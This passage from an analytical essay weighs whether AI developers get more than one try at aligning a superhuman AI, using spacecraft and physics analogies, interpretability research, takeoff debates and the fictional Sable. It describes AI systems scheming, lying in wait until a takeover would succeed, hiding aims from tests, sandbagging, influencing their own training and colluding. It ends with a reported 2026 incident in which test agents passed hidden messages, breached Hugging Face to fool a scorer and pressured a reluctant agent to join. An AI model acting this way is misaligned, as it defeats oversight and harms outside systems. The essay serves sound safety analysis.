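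Curiosity's engineers knew roughly how much gravity and air would differ on Mars, and they could study six earlier successful landings. AI developers have no earlier crossing of the gap to study and no agreed list of what will change. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that the change will be far larger than the change from a NASA test chamber to space, and that people understand AI minds far less well than NASA understood space. A commenter replies that the real disagreement is about how much evidence transfers, a quantitative question that the essay's arguments don't settle. The two spacecraft don't settle it either, but they do show that a good theory has to come with a fairly complete account of the conditions in which it will be applied.

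Yudkowsky adds that aerospace engineers would refuse to use their methods to build a contagious virus that stopped people from ageing. A space-probe project starts with a design that should work according to known science if nothing unexpected happens. The engineers then spend years looking for unexpected problems. Nobody has such a design for the virus, and he thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence.

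### Newton's formula near the speed of light

Even an excellent theory can fail in conditions where nobody has tested it, as Newton's mechanics does near the speed of light. In a thought experiment from the supplement, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Earth's scientists in this scenario have just discovered Newton's theory and want to go ahead.

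Newton's formula for an object's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The correct formula, from Einstein's special relativity, is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The table gives both energies as multiples of mc².

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Newton | Einstein | Error in Newton's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% too low |
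| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% too low |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 1.294 | too low by a factor of 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 6.089 | too low by a factor of 12.4 |

At the speed of the Earth around the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a hundred million. But if the scientists have to send a package ten light years at 0.9 of light speed and give it the energy that Newton's formula prescribes, it will reach only about 0.70 of light speed and arrive after 14.2 years instead of 11.1.

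There would be a few advance hints, the best known in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly shifts, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In the nineteenth century astronomers found an unexplained remainder, now put at 43 arcseconds per century, which would take about 8,400 years to add up to one degree. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a regulator brave enough to forbid the delivery because of this remainder. They admit that a realistic regulator probably couldn't tell that the delivery had to be forbidden.

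It would have been even harder than they suggest. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and the cause turned out to be an undiscovered planet, Neptune, so an apparent failure of Newton's theory ended up supporting it. Astronomers reasonably looked for another planet near Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that the discrepancy would also disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. A regulator who accepted this would no longer have had Mercury as a reason to object, but Hall's explanation was wrong and the package would still have been three years late. His change to gravity didn't explain another hint that the supplement lists, that light seems to move at the same speed in all directions at all times of year. But to use that hint, the regulator would have had to realise that it had something to do with the energy of a package.

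The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail badly in a new range. It can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose a theory that they knew had failed. Newton's laws also survived many extensions to new conditions, including spaceflight to other planets. To estimate how often theories fail, someone would have to collect cases without knowing how they turned out, then count the failures. The error in Newton's formula also grows smoothly with speed, so scientists who could run a test at three-tenths of light speed would be clearly warned by a result about 7% above the formula's prediction. But Newton had a precise theory that made correct predictions across a huge range, and nobody has anything comparable for AI.

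### What a theory of AI minds would have to predict

Such a theory wouldn't have to predict everything an AI did, as long as it reliably ruled out an attempt to take over. Similarly, NASA's simulation predicted only that Curiosity would land somewhere within an ellipse about 19 kilometres long that kept clear of a mountain.

To replace the missing test, a theory would have to predict what state the AI's mind would enter when it saw a real opportunity, and what it would do in that state. Researchers would then have to recognise that state, or whatever leads to it, from the numbers inside a model that had never had the opportunity. The theory would also have to hold for smarter successors. The supplement calls this an "unfair" level of predictability and control.

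Interpretability is the most direct attempt to build such a theory. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope that each item, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. They look at which texts activate a feature, and strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's output changes. If the output changes, the feature probably helps produce it. Researchers also try to trace how features combine into "circuits" that carry out particular tasks.

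*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how far this work had come by November 2026. Researchers had been able to extract features from models with billions of weights since 2024, and could use what they found to steer and monitor models. But the survey concludes that understanding has lagged behind capabilities, and that it is unclear whether present approaches can catch the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that behaves well to hide its aims. One known weakness is that training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model, from different random starting values, can produce different features. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore depend partly on the tool that found it. The survey lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

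Results about one model may also not apply to the next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when two models share a mechanism, and suggests some features that might help predict when they do. Without such a theory, researchers who fully understood today's best model would still have to guess how much of that understanding applied to a successor.

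Predicting how the same model will behave in new conditions is also difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a full understanding of a model might make this possible, but describes detecting failures of generalisation as "a significant challenge" for current methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes finding the activations that respond to unfamiliar data and training the model to rely on those that help. This could make models more reliable in many practical settings, but researchers need some of the unfamiliar data first, and they have none from an AI with a real chance to take over.

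By late 2026, interpretability research had produced useful instruments and some explanations of small pieces of behaviour, but nothing that could do for an AI what the landing simulation did for Curiosity.

### Whether networks are more forgiving than rockets

Some critics think comparisons with spacecraft make the problem look harder than it is. *IABIED Book Review* summarises a post that gives several reasons. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, whereas a rocket would fail at once if engineers swapped its fuel tank with one of its fins. Researchers can also add or subtract a pattern of activations to change one kind of behaviour without wrecking the rest. Networks often become more robust as they get larger, while more complicated rockets usually have more ways to fail.

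Training also seems more regular than one might expect from a process that starts with random numbers. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues found paths between networks from separate training runs, so that one set of weights could change gradually into the other while the network kept performing well. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks arrange what they have learned so similarly that parts of one can work with parts of another without further training.

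These findings are in tension with a suggestion in Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that repeating the training would give different results each time. A participant in an online discussion of the book argues that if training were that unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why companies can improve a model's behaviour by having another model rate its answers. The participant still thinks it quite probable that everyone will die. Their worry is that developers don't know which training data would produce the aims they want, and that checking will get harder as AIs generate more of the data.

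This disagreement matters for the gap because, if training is regular, developers can study how training data and network design shape the result, and might learn the rules while it is still safe to do so. If training is chaotic, a good result from one run is weak evidence even about the next run with the same data. The evidence about today's networks favours regularity, at least in what they learn to do. It is less clear that this holds for the preferences of a system much more capable than any studied so far.

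Regularity wouldn't guarantee good aims, though. The AI that ran past the coin could have learned the same aim, running to the end of the level, every time its makers retrained it. A network's tolerance of damage also doesn't help much if its aims are bad, because a model that keeps its abilities when someone swaps two layers may well keep an unwanted aim too.

Regular behaviour on familiar data also doesn't imply that models will agree on unfamiliar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 small models that learned to classify strings of brackets. The string "(())" is properly nested, but ")(" isn't, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model that checks nesting and one that only counts brackets will agree on many strings but disagree on ")(". When the researchers tested the models on kinds of strings that hadn't appeared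 in training, the models fell into clusters, each following a systematic rule.

Both sides can use this result. The models followed a few recognisable rules rather than behaving chaotically. But separate training runs didn't all lead to the same rule, which is a modest version of what Chapter 4 suggests. If an AI's aims varied like this, its developers might get one of a few sets of aims that all do equally well in tests, without knowing which.

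The researchers could often tell which rule a model would apply to new strings by examining its internal structure on familiar ones. Models with a certain attention pattern (which parts of the input the network draws on) usually checked nesting when they met new strings. A theory of AI minds would need to make this kind of prediction. In one version of the experiment, however, disabling the structure left the model's behaviour on new strings unchanged. The structure was a sign of the rule but did not carry it out, and such a sign could easily become unreliable in a different model.

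The researchers also had to run the models on the new strings to learn that the sign worked. Nobody can check a prediction about a takeover that way, but developers could check many predictions about smaller changes. They could examine a model, write down how it will behave in new conditions, and then test it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* observes that interpretability researchers rarely do this. By contrast, Way compared Curiosity's flight with the simulation soon after landing so that the next mission could use a better simulation. If one in five such predictions about AI turned out wrong in harmless cases, developers would have good reason not to risk everyone's lives on the next prediction.

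## Whether the argument needs a sudden jump in AI capability

If AI improved in small steps with enough time between them, developers could check many such predictions and change their methods when one failed. Collier thinks this undermines the claim that people get only one shot. She writes that "we'll have more than one shot at the goal" if progress is continuous, even if it is also fairly fast. She accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on a hard takeoff, which she calls a "fast takeoff". The book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that they have spent plenty of time there. He told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and she replied in her revised review, "I disagree".

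Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a similar objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He finds the book's view of AI too "binary". AIs reach human level at different times in different skills, so he sees no single moment at which they become superhuman. He adds that people use AIs for defence and research, so they get stronger as AIs improve. He expects noticeable intervals between an AI that matches a top hacker of 2025, one that matches a top hacking team, and one that matches the best national agency.

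### Small steps and what a failure costs

How fast AI improves is different from how large each step is. If a company made no progress for ten years and then improved its AI tenfold in a single step, its progress would be slow but discontinuous. If it made the same improvement in a thousand tiny steps within a month, its progress would be continuous but extremely fast. The gap between before and after doesn't depend on either speed or step size. Yudkowsky replied to Barak that methods still have to work on both sides of the gap, even if there is "continuous motion" from one side to the other.

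The book illustrates this with a ladder that AI companies climb in the dark (p. 205). Each rung except the top one brings five times as much money as the one below it. Reaching the top rung makes the ladder explode and kill everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. The companies climb one rung at a time, so their progress is gradual until the explosion. Barak replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest that the world is like this.

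A commenter on his post asks what could change gradually as AIs approach the power to take over. It probably isn't the number of attempts people get, because it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if they fail to align it three times in a row. But the chance that the next model is the fatal one could rise gradually, even if any given model would either kill everyone or not. The commenter compares this to exponential growth, where a population dies out if its growth factor is slightly below one and grows rapidly if it is slightly above. Suppose there are a thousand copies of an escaped AI, which make new copies while people delete old ones. If the number changes by a factor of 0.99 in each round, the copies will almost certainly be gone after a thousand rounds. If the factor is 1.01, there will be about 21 million. A small improvement in the AI could raise the factor from 0.99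 to 1.01.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms compares the hope for gradual progress to a role-playing game in which the player builds skill on weak enemies before facing the boss. He thinks this practice would help, but a player who loses to a weak enemy and tries again hasn't had a second attempt at the boss. Gradual progress also helps only if alignment work stays relevant from one day to the next.

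Harms and Yudkowsky are right that gradual progress doesn't give people a second try at an AI that could defeat them. Collier's point is stronger as a claim about how likely methods that worked on earlier AIs are to work on later ones. If Tuesday's AI is only slightly different from Monday's, Monday's methods will probably work on most of it. A big jump would remove that reason for optimism.

Another commenter on Harms's essay denies that there will ever be a single AI that people have to get right. The commenter compares AI to genetically enhanced humans who become a little smarter with each generation. They might gradually fill the top positions in companies and governments, though nobody could name the day someone created "the superhuman". A participant replies that the argument requires only an AI or group of AIs that people couldn't contain if it turned out to be misaligned, not an identifiable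 day when it was created. To avoid ever building one, people would have to be able to contain and correct every failure at every stage. Another participant doubts that they could, because the point of no return may come long before anybody notices a takeover. As an example, this participant says that much of the stock market's value already depends on AI investment, and that people now use this dependence as an argument against stopping.

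### Sable's sixteen hours

Critics and defenders disagree most concretely about Sable, the AI in chapters 7 to 9, whose story illustrates how an AI might cross the gap. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video producers AI in Context, quotes the relevant passages. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. The company that made it, Galvanic, sets it to work overnight on math problems, and in sixteen hours it produces over a trillion of these lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

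Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that worked on earlier models. During the night, Sable has so many thoughts about how to think that they turn into something like a new language, which differs from the old one as science differs from folk theory. An alarm that should go off doesn't, and Sable realises that it wants new skills and can influence its own training. Galvanic will train Sable the next day on the answers it gives, so Sable repeats the thoughts it wants to strengthen while solving a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, but holds back to avoid attention.

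In a comment replying to Harms, Clara Collier describes an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with an ability and a desire to escape that no earlier model had. She no longer thinks the book needs explosive self-improvement, but she thinks its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems. In the story, no earlier model could change itself during training to reason better. She asks why studying Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o1 wouldn't help people contain Sable if it just does more of what those models already did.

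One defender of the book replies that Sable has the same general ability as before to look at a problem and try things until something works, but now has more of it. Another quotes the book's statement that Sable's new thoughts are not really unprecedented, since models had thought about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, and points out that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, made it reason in numbers. In the real world, GPT-5 also combined several large changes since GPT-4, including the use of outside tools, training on problems with checkable answers and data produced by other models. The second defender still expects reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story.

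The best answer to Collier's question is that a safeguard can fail suddenly without any large gain in the AI's ability. In the book's example, an alarm detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It works in English and Spanish, but fails once the thinker starts to explain storms by electricity and air pressure. Safeguards on real chatbots have failed in a similar way. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. One commenter imagines an overseer with no sense of humour monitoring a model that has just learned sarcasm, which the overseer could misread even if the model hadn't become much smarter.

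This shows that small changes can defeat a safeguard, but not that every safeguard will eventually fail. Collier notes that many have worked well. She also objects that the story's descriptions of safeguards as "shallow" and the AI's capabilities as "deep" make the safeguards sound certain to fail without giving a reason to think they will.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the online supplement, that Sable's story "isn't a prediction". In another supplement page, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they describe the part after Sable's escape as "especially slow and comprehensible". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and skipped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. Harms adds that they kept Sable from improving itself much until after it controls the planet to show that the argument doesn't need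 an intelligence explosion.

The story is therefore slow compared with what Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, but it still contains large jumps. A comment titled *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* lists several. Galvanic is impressed when Sable proves some modest theorems, though Sable can comfortably prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI that good would already be useful for many kinds of work, perhaps including safety research, but the story hardly mentions how AI has changed the world. A real company would probably have found and used a poor version of the new scaling method first. No other AI does anything important in the story, though rivals would probably have built something similar.

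The commenter puts the story in roughly the most discontinuous 15% of possibilities, and AI 2027, the scenario of rapid progress, in the top 35%. The commenter thinks a smoother world would be substantially less risky, though not necessarily safe. AI in Context left most of the technical novelties out of its own version, in which Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. Its producers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. That is a reasonable claim about danger, but it gives much less support to the near-certainty in the book's title, because in a smoother story Galvanic would have more chances to notice what Sable could do.

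### One percentage point a day

Another commenter on Barak's post gives a simple model in which gradual progress has a sudden result. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, as it becomes smarter or gains resources. The AI knows its chance and will try once that chance reaches 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on day 23 it tries to take over. Its ability never jumps, and its good behaviour on day 22 doesn't show what it will do the next day.

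A very cautious company might try to trick the AI into acting early. Suppose its testers make the AI overestimate its chance of success by five percentage points. The AI then acts on day 18, when it believes its chance is 23% but the real figure is 18%. People have an 82% chance of surviving, and if they do, they have caught an AI they might otherwise have trusted.

If an AI acts once it estimates its chance of success at T, and that estimate is e points too high, its true chance when it acts is T − e.

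| Estimated chance at which the AI acts | True chance if nobody tricks it | True chance if its estimate is 5 points too high | Error needed to bring the true chance down to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23% | 23% | 18% | 22 points |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 49 points |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 98 points |

The trick works poorly on a patient AI. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the testers can bring the attempt forward from day 99 to day 94, but its true chance of winning will then be 94%. To provoke it while it is almost powerless, they would have to convince it that it is almost certain to win.

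Surviving the attempt on day 18 wouldn't end the danger either. The developers would want to study the AI and retrain it, and each experiment might give it another 18% chance to succeed. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success in five experiments would be 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. The commenter isn't sure what the experiments should be, and worries that retraining might only make the AI wait a few more days.

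The model assumes there is only one AI. Barak objects that there would be many copies, and models from several companies, so people might catch some of them. If different AIs had different thresholds, the least patient would act first and might give people a warning. The model also assumes a fixed threshold. An AI that put in effort in proportion to its chance of success would try feebly on day 1 and harder on day 10, which would warn people, though the commenter thinks this would be an "insanely bad strategy" for the AI. Finally, the model assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. If it overestimated them by ten points without any help from testers, it would act at a true 13%, and if it underestimated them by ten, it would wait until 33%.

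Barak also objects that the argument requires the AI to have an aim worth waiting for. In the model, the AI wants nothing that it could get by misbehaving on day 5. Barak expects an AI with hidden aims to act on some of them earlier, when people would notice. He also doubts that one AI would stay quiet so that a later one could take over.

A more gradual path might also be hard to arrange. Training changes a model a little at a time, but companies release new models in steps. If a company released a new model every 30 days, its models might have chances of 0%, 30% and 60%, and none would be in the range where the trick helps. The AI released on day 30 would act when its true chance was 30%, whether or not the testers had inflated its estimate by five points.

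Nobody can confidently measure the two chances in the model, either. The commenter notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said they couldn't determine whether their latest models crossed certain thresholds for helping people make dangerous weapons. An AI's chance of taking over the world would presumably be even harder to determine, let alone the AI's own estimate of that chance.

These assumptions are too simple for the model to predict anything, but it does show that continuous progress doesn't imply more than one shot. Whether people get a warning also depends on how patient the AI is. An impatient AI might make several failed attempts that people could study. If the AI is patient, people could watch its abilities grow smoothly for 98 days and still get no warning.

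### What speed changes

The speed of progress determines how long people have to use what they learn. In the model, the AI's developers have five days between day 18 and day 23. If the AI's chance rose by one point a month instead, they would have five months to study it, improve its security or persuade other companies to stop. In the discussion of Barak's post, Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that progress will be fairly continuous, but he expects it to be so fast that no AI will take over its company's data centre and get caught before another takes over the world. Slow, continuous progress would therefore help Collier's case much more than fast, continuous progress, although she thinks both would give people more than one shot.

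The best evidence on speed comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

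Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If that is right and the overall rate has doubled, progress without this help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

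The rate of progress can double without a jump in capability. In the percentage-point model, the AI would gain two points a day instead of one and reach 23% halfway through day 12, still passing through every level on the way. But developers would have only half as long to react at each level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He says that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AIs do the research that makes better AIs, may be less than a year away. If the rate of progress were twice the old one this year and doubled again each year, eight years of progress at the old rate would take two and a quarter years. METR's estimate doesn't show that this will happen, but it makes a long, slow approach to the gap look less likely.

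Results on hacking tests have changed even more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. The change in estimate raises the growth in task length over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

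In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a person about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December, the two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was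 defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company.

Gradual improvement can produce what looks like a sudden jump from no successes to success in every run. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right, with the same independent chance each time. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 72%, and at 99.9%, to about 97%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real models can retry a step. But taking over the world would also require many steps, and AIs might improve smoothly at each of them while their chance of completing the whole plan rose from almost nothing to almost certain over a few generations. Someone could see this coming by tracking the steps completed, as AISI could when Mythos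 Preview averaged 22 out of 32, but not by counting only completed attacks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which is a further problem for anyone hoping to see the danger coming. It may be hard to tell when an AI has crossed even a threshold that its developer set in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

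## Whether smaller failures would teach enough in time

Even if nobody can measure how close an AI is to taking over, people could learn from what it does wrong along the way. Boaz Barak puts most of his hope in this. In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he imagines a sequence of models, M₁, M₂, M₃, ..., each slightly more capable than the last. Developers who have dealt with the first n models have to extend their methods only to model n + 1, rather than go straight from a chatbot that gives out drug recipes to an AI that could take over the world. Another participant compares crossing the gap to a football team going from training to game day. Barak replies that there is no single game day, because companies already use the models for real work and keep giving them longer tasks and more autonomy.

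To take over, a model would need both the ability and a tendency to act secretly for its own ends and resist attempts to change its goals. Barak thinks this tendency would change gradually from one model to the next. If it grew, developers might miss it in the laboratory, but people would see its effects in the real world long before any model could kill everyone. He expects the harm to grow exponentially, as AI's abilities have.

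He doesn't predict a good outcome. He thinks present alignment methods won't work on much more capable AIs, and that people might explain the failures away or not fix them in time. But in that case, he writes, they would have "had many shots and missed them all". He thinks this view calls for very different policies from the near-total ban the book proposes.

The number of warnings would depend on how fast the harm grew. Suppose the worst AI accident of one year kills ten people. If each year's worst accident kills ten times as many people as the last, the toll would exceed the world's population after nine years. If each kills a thousand times as many, that would take three years, and the last accident that anyone survives would kill ten million people.

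One commenter doubts that failures will grow in size, arguing that current methods don't rule out failures above some level of catastrophe, so it is better to see them as "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is 0.01% in the first year, 0.1% in the second, 1% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The chance that no fatal failure occurs in the first three years is then 98.9%, and people enter the fourth without having seen a smaller version of what might kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on the supplement's page *Will there be warning shots?*. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

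Clumsy AIs might cause bigger and bigger accidents while the chance of a takeover rose unnoticed. The accidents would then help people prevent a takeover only if both had the same causes.

### A chain of successors

In a separate online discussion, another critic of the book proposes a plan based on the step-by-step picture. People would first build an AI they could trust with research projects that take a person about a year. That AI would align a slightly more capable successor, which would align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Once AIs were building things too complicated for people to check, slightly weaker AIs would check them. No AI would have to align one much smarter than itself, and more capable AIs could put more work into the checking.

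Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan on page 190 of the book. They argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, and that one that could would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". The critic replies that the first AI in the chain doesn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers. That answers the objection that the AI would be too smart, but people would still have to trust it. A defender of the book points out that Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks. Software can check many programming answers, but it is much harder to check whether a change will make an AI more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. Another participant adds that an AI able to do a year of research could probably reason about anything, including why it was doing the research and what it might do with more power.

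The critic thinks that such an AI might scheme or might simply follow instructions, and that nobody should be confident either way. The defender answers that a question can seem open just because one hasn't worked it out. For example, the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, has to be 0 because 10 is one of those numbers, but someone who hadn't noticed this might think every digit equally likely. Nobody has produced an equally short argument that a trained AI will scheme, though, and the critic is entitled to one before accepting near-certainty.

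Even if the first AI were trustworthy, the risk would accumulate over the steps, as it does over repeated critical tries. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has just under a 50% chance of surviving thirty-five steps. Smaller steps help only if the risk of each one falls faster than the number of steps rises. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence would fail 40% of the time. Ten steps with a 4% risk each would still fail about 34% of the time, but ten steps with a 0.4% risk each would fail only about 4%.

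The risk of each step depends on how much solving one problem helps with the next, and the defender doubts that it helps much. Stopping a model from inventing facts does little to stop it from flattering its users, and alignment may consist of thousands of such separate problems. The defender compares this to computer security, where engineers keep fixing vulnerabilities while new features introduce others. The plan looks much better if alignment has a simple core that one AI could pass on to the next, such as a general willingness to accept correction, but it is not clear that alignment has such a core.

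### Schemers nobody can catch

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes a situation in which people would stop learning anything from Barak's steps. He broadly agrees that people will probably be able to study schemers, AIs that hide their intentions, before they become dangerous. But suppose that all schemers above some level of capability, X, can lie in wait undetected, while AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Suppose also that the schemers are loosely allied, so that an early one is content to let a later one take over. People could then study only schemers below X, and the methods they developed would have to keep working up to Y. AI might still improve in small steps between X and Y, but nobody would know whether the methods still worked after any of them.

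Schemers below X might be a poor guide to the dangerous ones, since an AI that gets caught differs in an important way from one that doesn't. Those just below X would be more similar, but developers would miss many of them. Developers also couldn't tell whether a new method had stopped the scheming or only made it harder to detect.

Suppose 50 out of 100 models scheme, and tests catch 40 of them. The developers adopt a new training method, and the tests catch only 10 of the next 100 models. The developers can't tell from this result whether the method worked. There may be only 12 or 13 schemers in the new group, with the tests still catching four in five, or there may still be 50, with the tests now catching only one in five.

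Barak accepts that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but he still expects studying current and upcoming models to produce useful results. He adds that those results may show that the problems get worse with scale and that nobody has a good solution yet. This would be worth knowing, but it would help only if developers then stopped or slowed down.

In *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)* (2025), Greenblatt has since proposed studying weak schemers first and working up to more capable ones. Schemers that arise naturally are hard to catch, and training many different ones is expensive. Developers would therefore start with cheap models that are barely able to scheme, and deliberately train a wide variety of them to scheme in ways that are easy to catch. They would use these models to improve their methods for detecting and preventing scheming, then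 apply the methods to slightly more capable models and repeat.

Greenblatt compares this to a proof by induction. The methods might never work properly on the weakest models, might get worse with each increase in capability, or might fail after a sudden jump in capability. He expects the gradual decline to be the main difficulty, because more capable schemers are harder to experiment on. Under the plan, developers could get some examples above X by training those models to be easy to catch, but that training would also make the models less like a schemer that really wanted to hide. He doesn't know how anyone could become very confident that the plan was working, but he thinks there would be a decent chance of seeing substantial warning signs if it failed.

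### Training away the warning

Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training the model until the behaviour becomes rare. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post wants them to make much more progress on this before they build more capable models. This participant argues that, because developers say they can control such problems, their models should almost never lie in their reasoning, delete a whole codebase or make a user's psychosis worse. Another participant sympathises but distrusts the goal of driving failures to zero, because researchers who pursue it will treat every fall in the failure rate as progress.

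A lower rate doesn't show that the model's aims have improved, as with retraining after a failed test. A third participant imagines developers who catch many schemers, retrain them and improve their monitoring each time. They might still miss one short thought in which a model decides not to consider a takeover until it could win, and they would find out too late.

This objection applies to some failures much more than others. A model that no longer deletes codebases has stopped doing the damage, whatever its reasons. But a model that no longer reveals a hidden aim may still have it, and recent models' ability to recognise tests makes this harder to rule out. A paper Barak co-wrote found some tendency to scheme in existing models, and a participant in the other discussion notes that the countermeasures reduced it without quite removing it. The remaining cases show that the tests can still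 detect some scheming. If the tests found none, it would be harder to tell whether the scheming had stopped or the tests were missing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a failure of roughly the kind Barak predicts happened at OpenAI, where he works. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Each agent (a model working on a task by itself, with tools) had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

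Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI with Greenblatt to find out what the agents did next, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that was supposed to provide them with software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

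The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to use didn't lead to the flag. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

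Many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and some refused to take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent held back because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent told it to go and gave it a six-minute deadline.

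OpenAI's technical report describes smaller failures in the preceding weeks, and what staff did about them.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | A team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much it mattered |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
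| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
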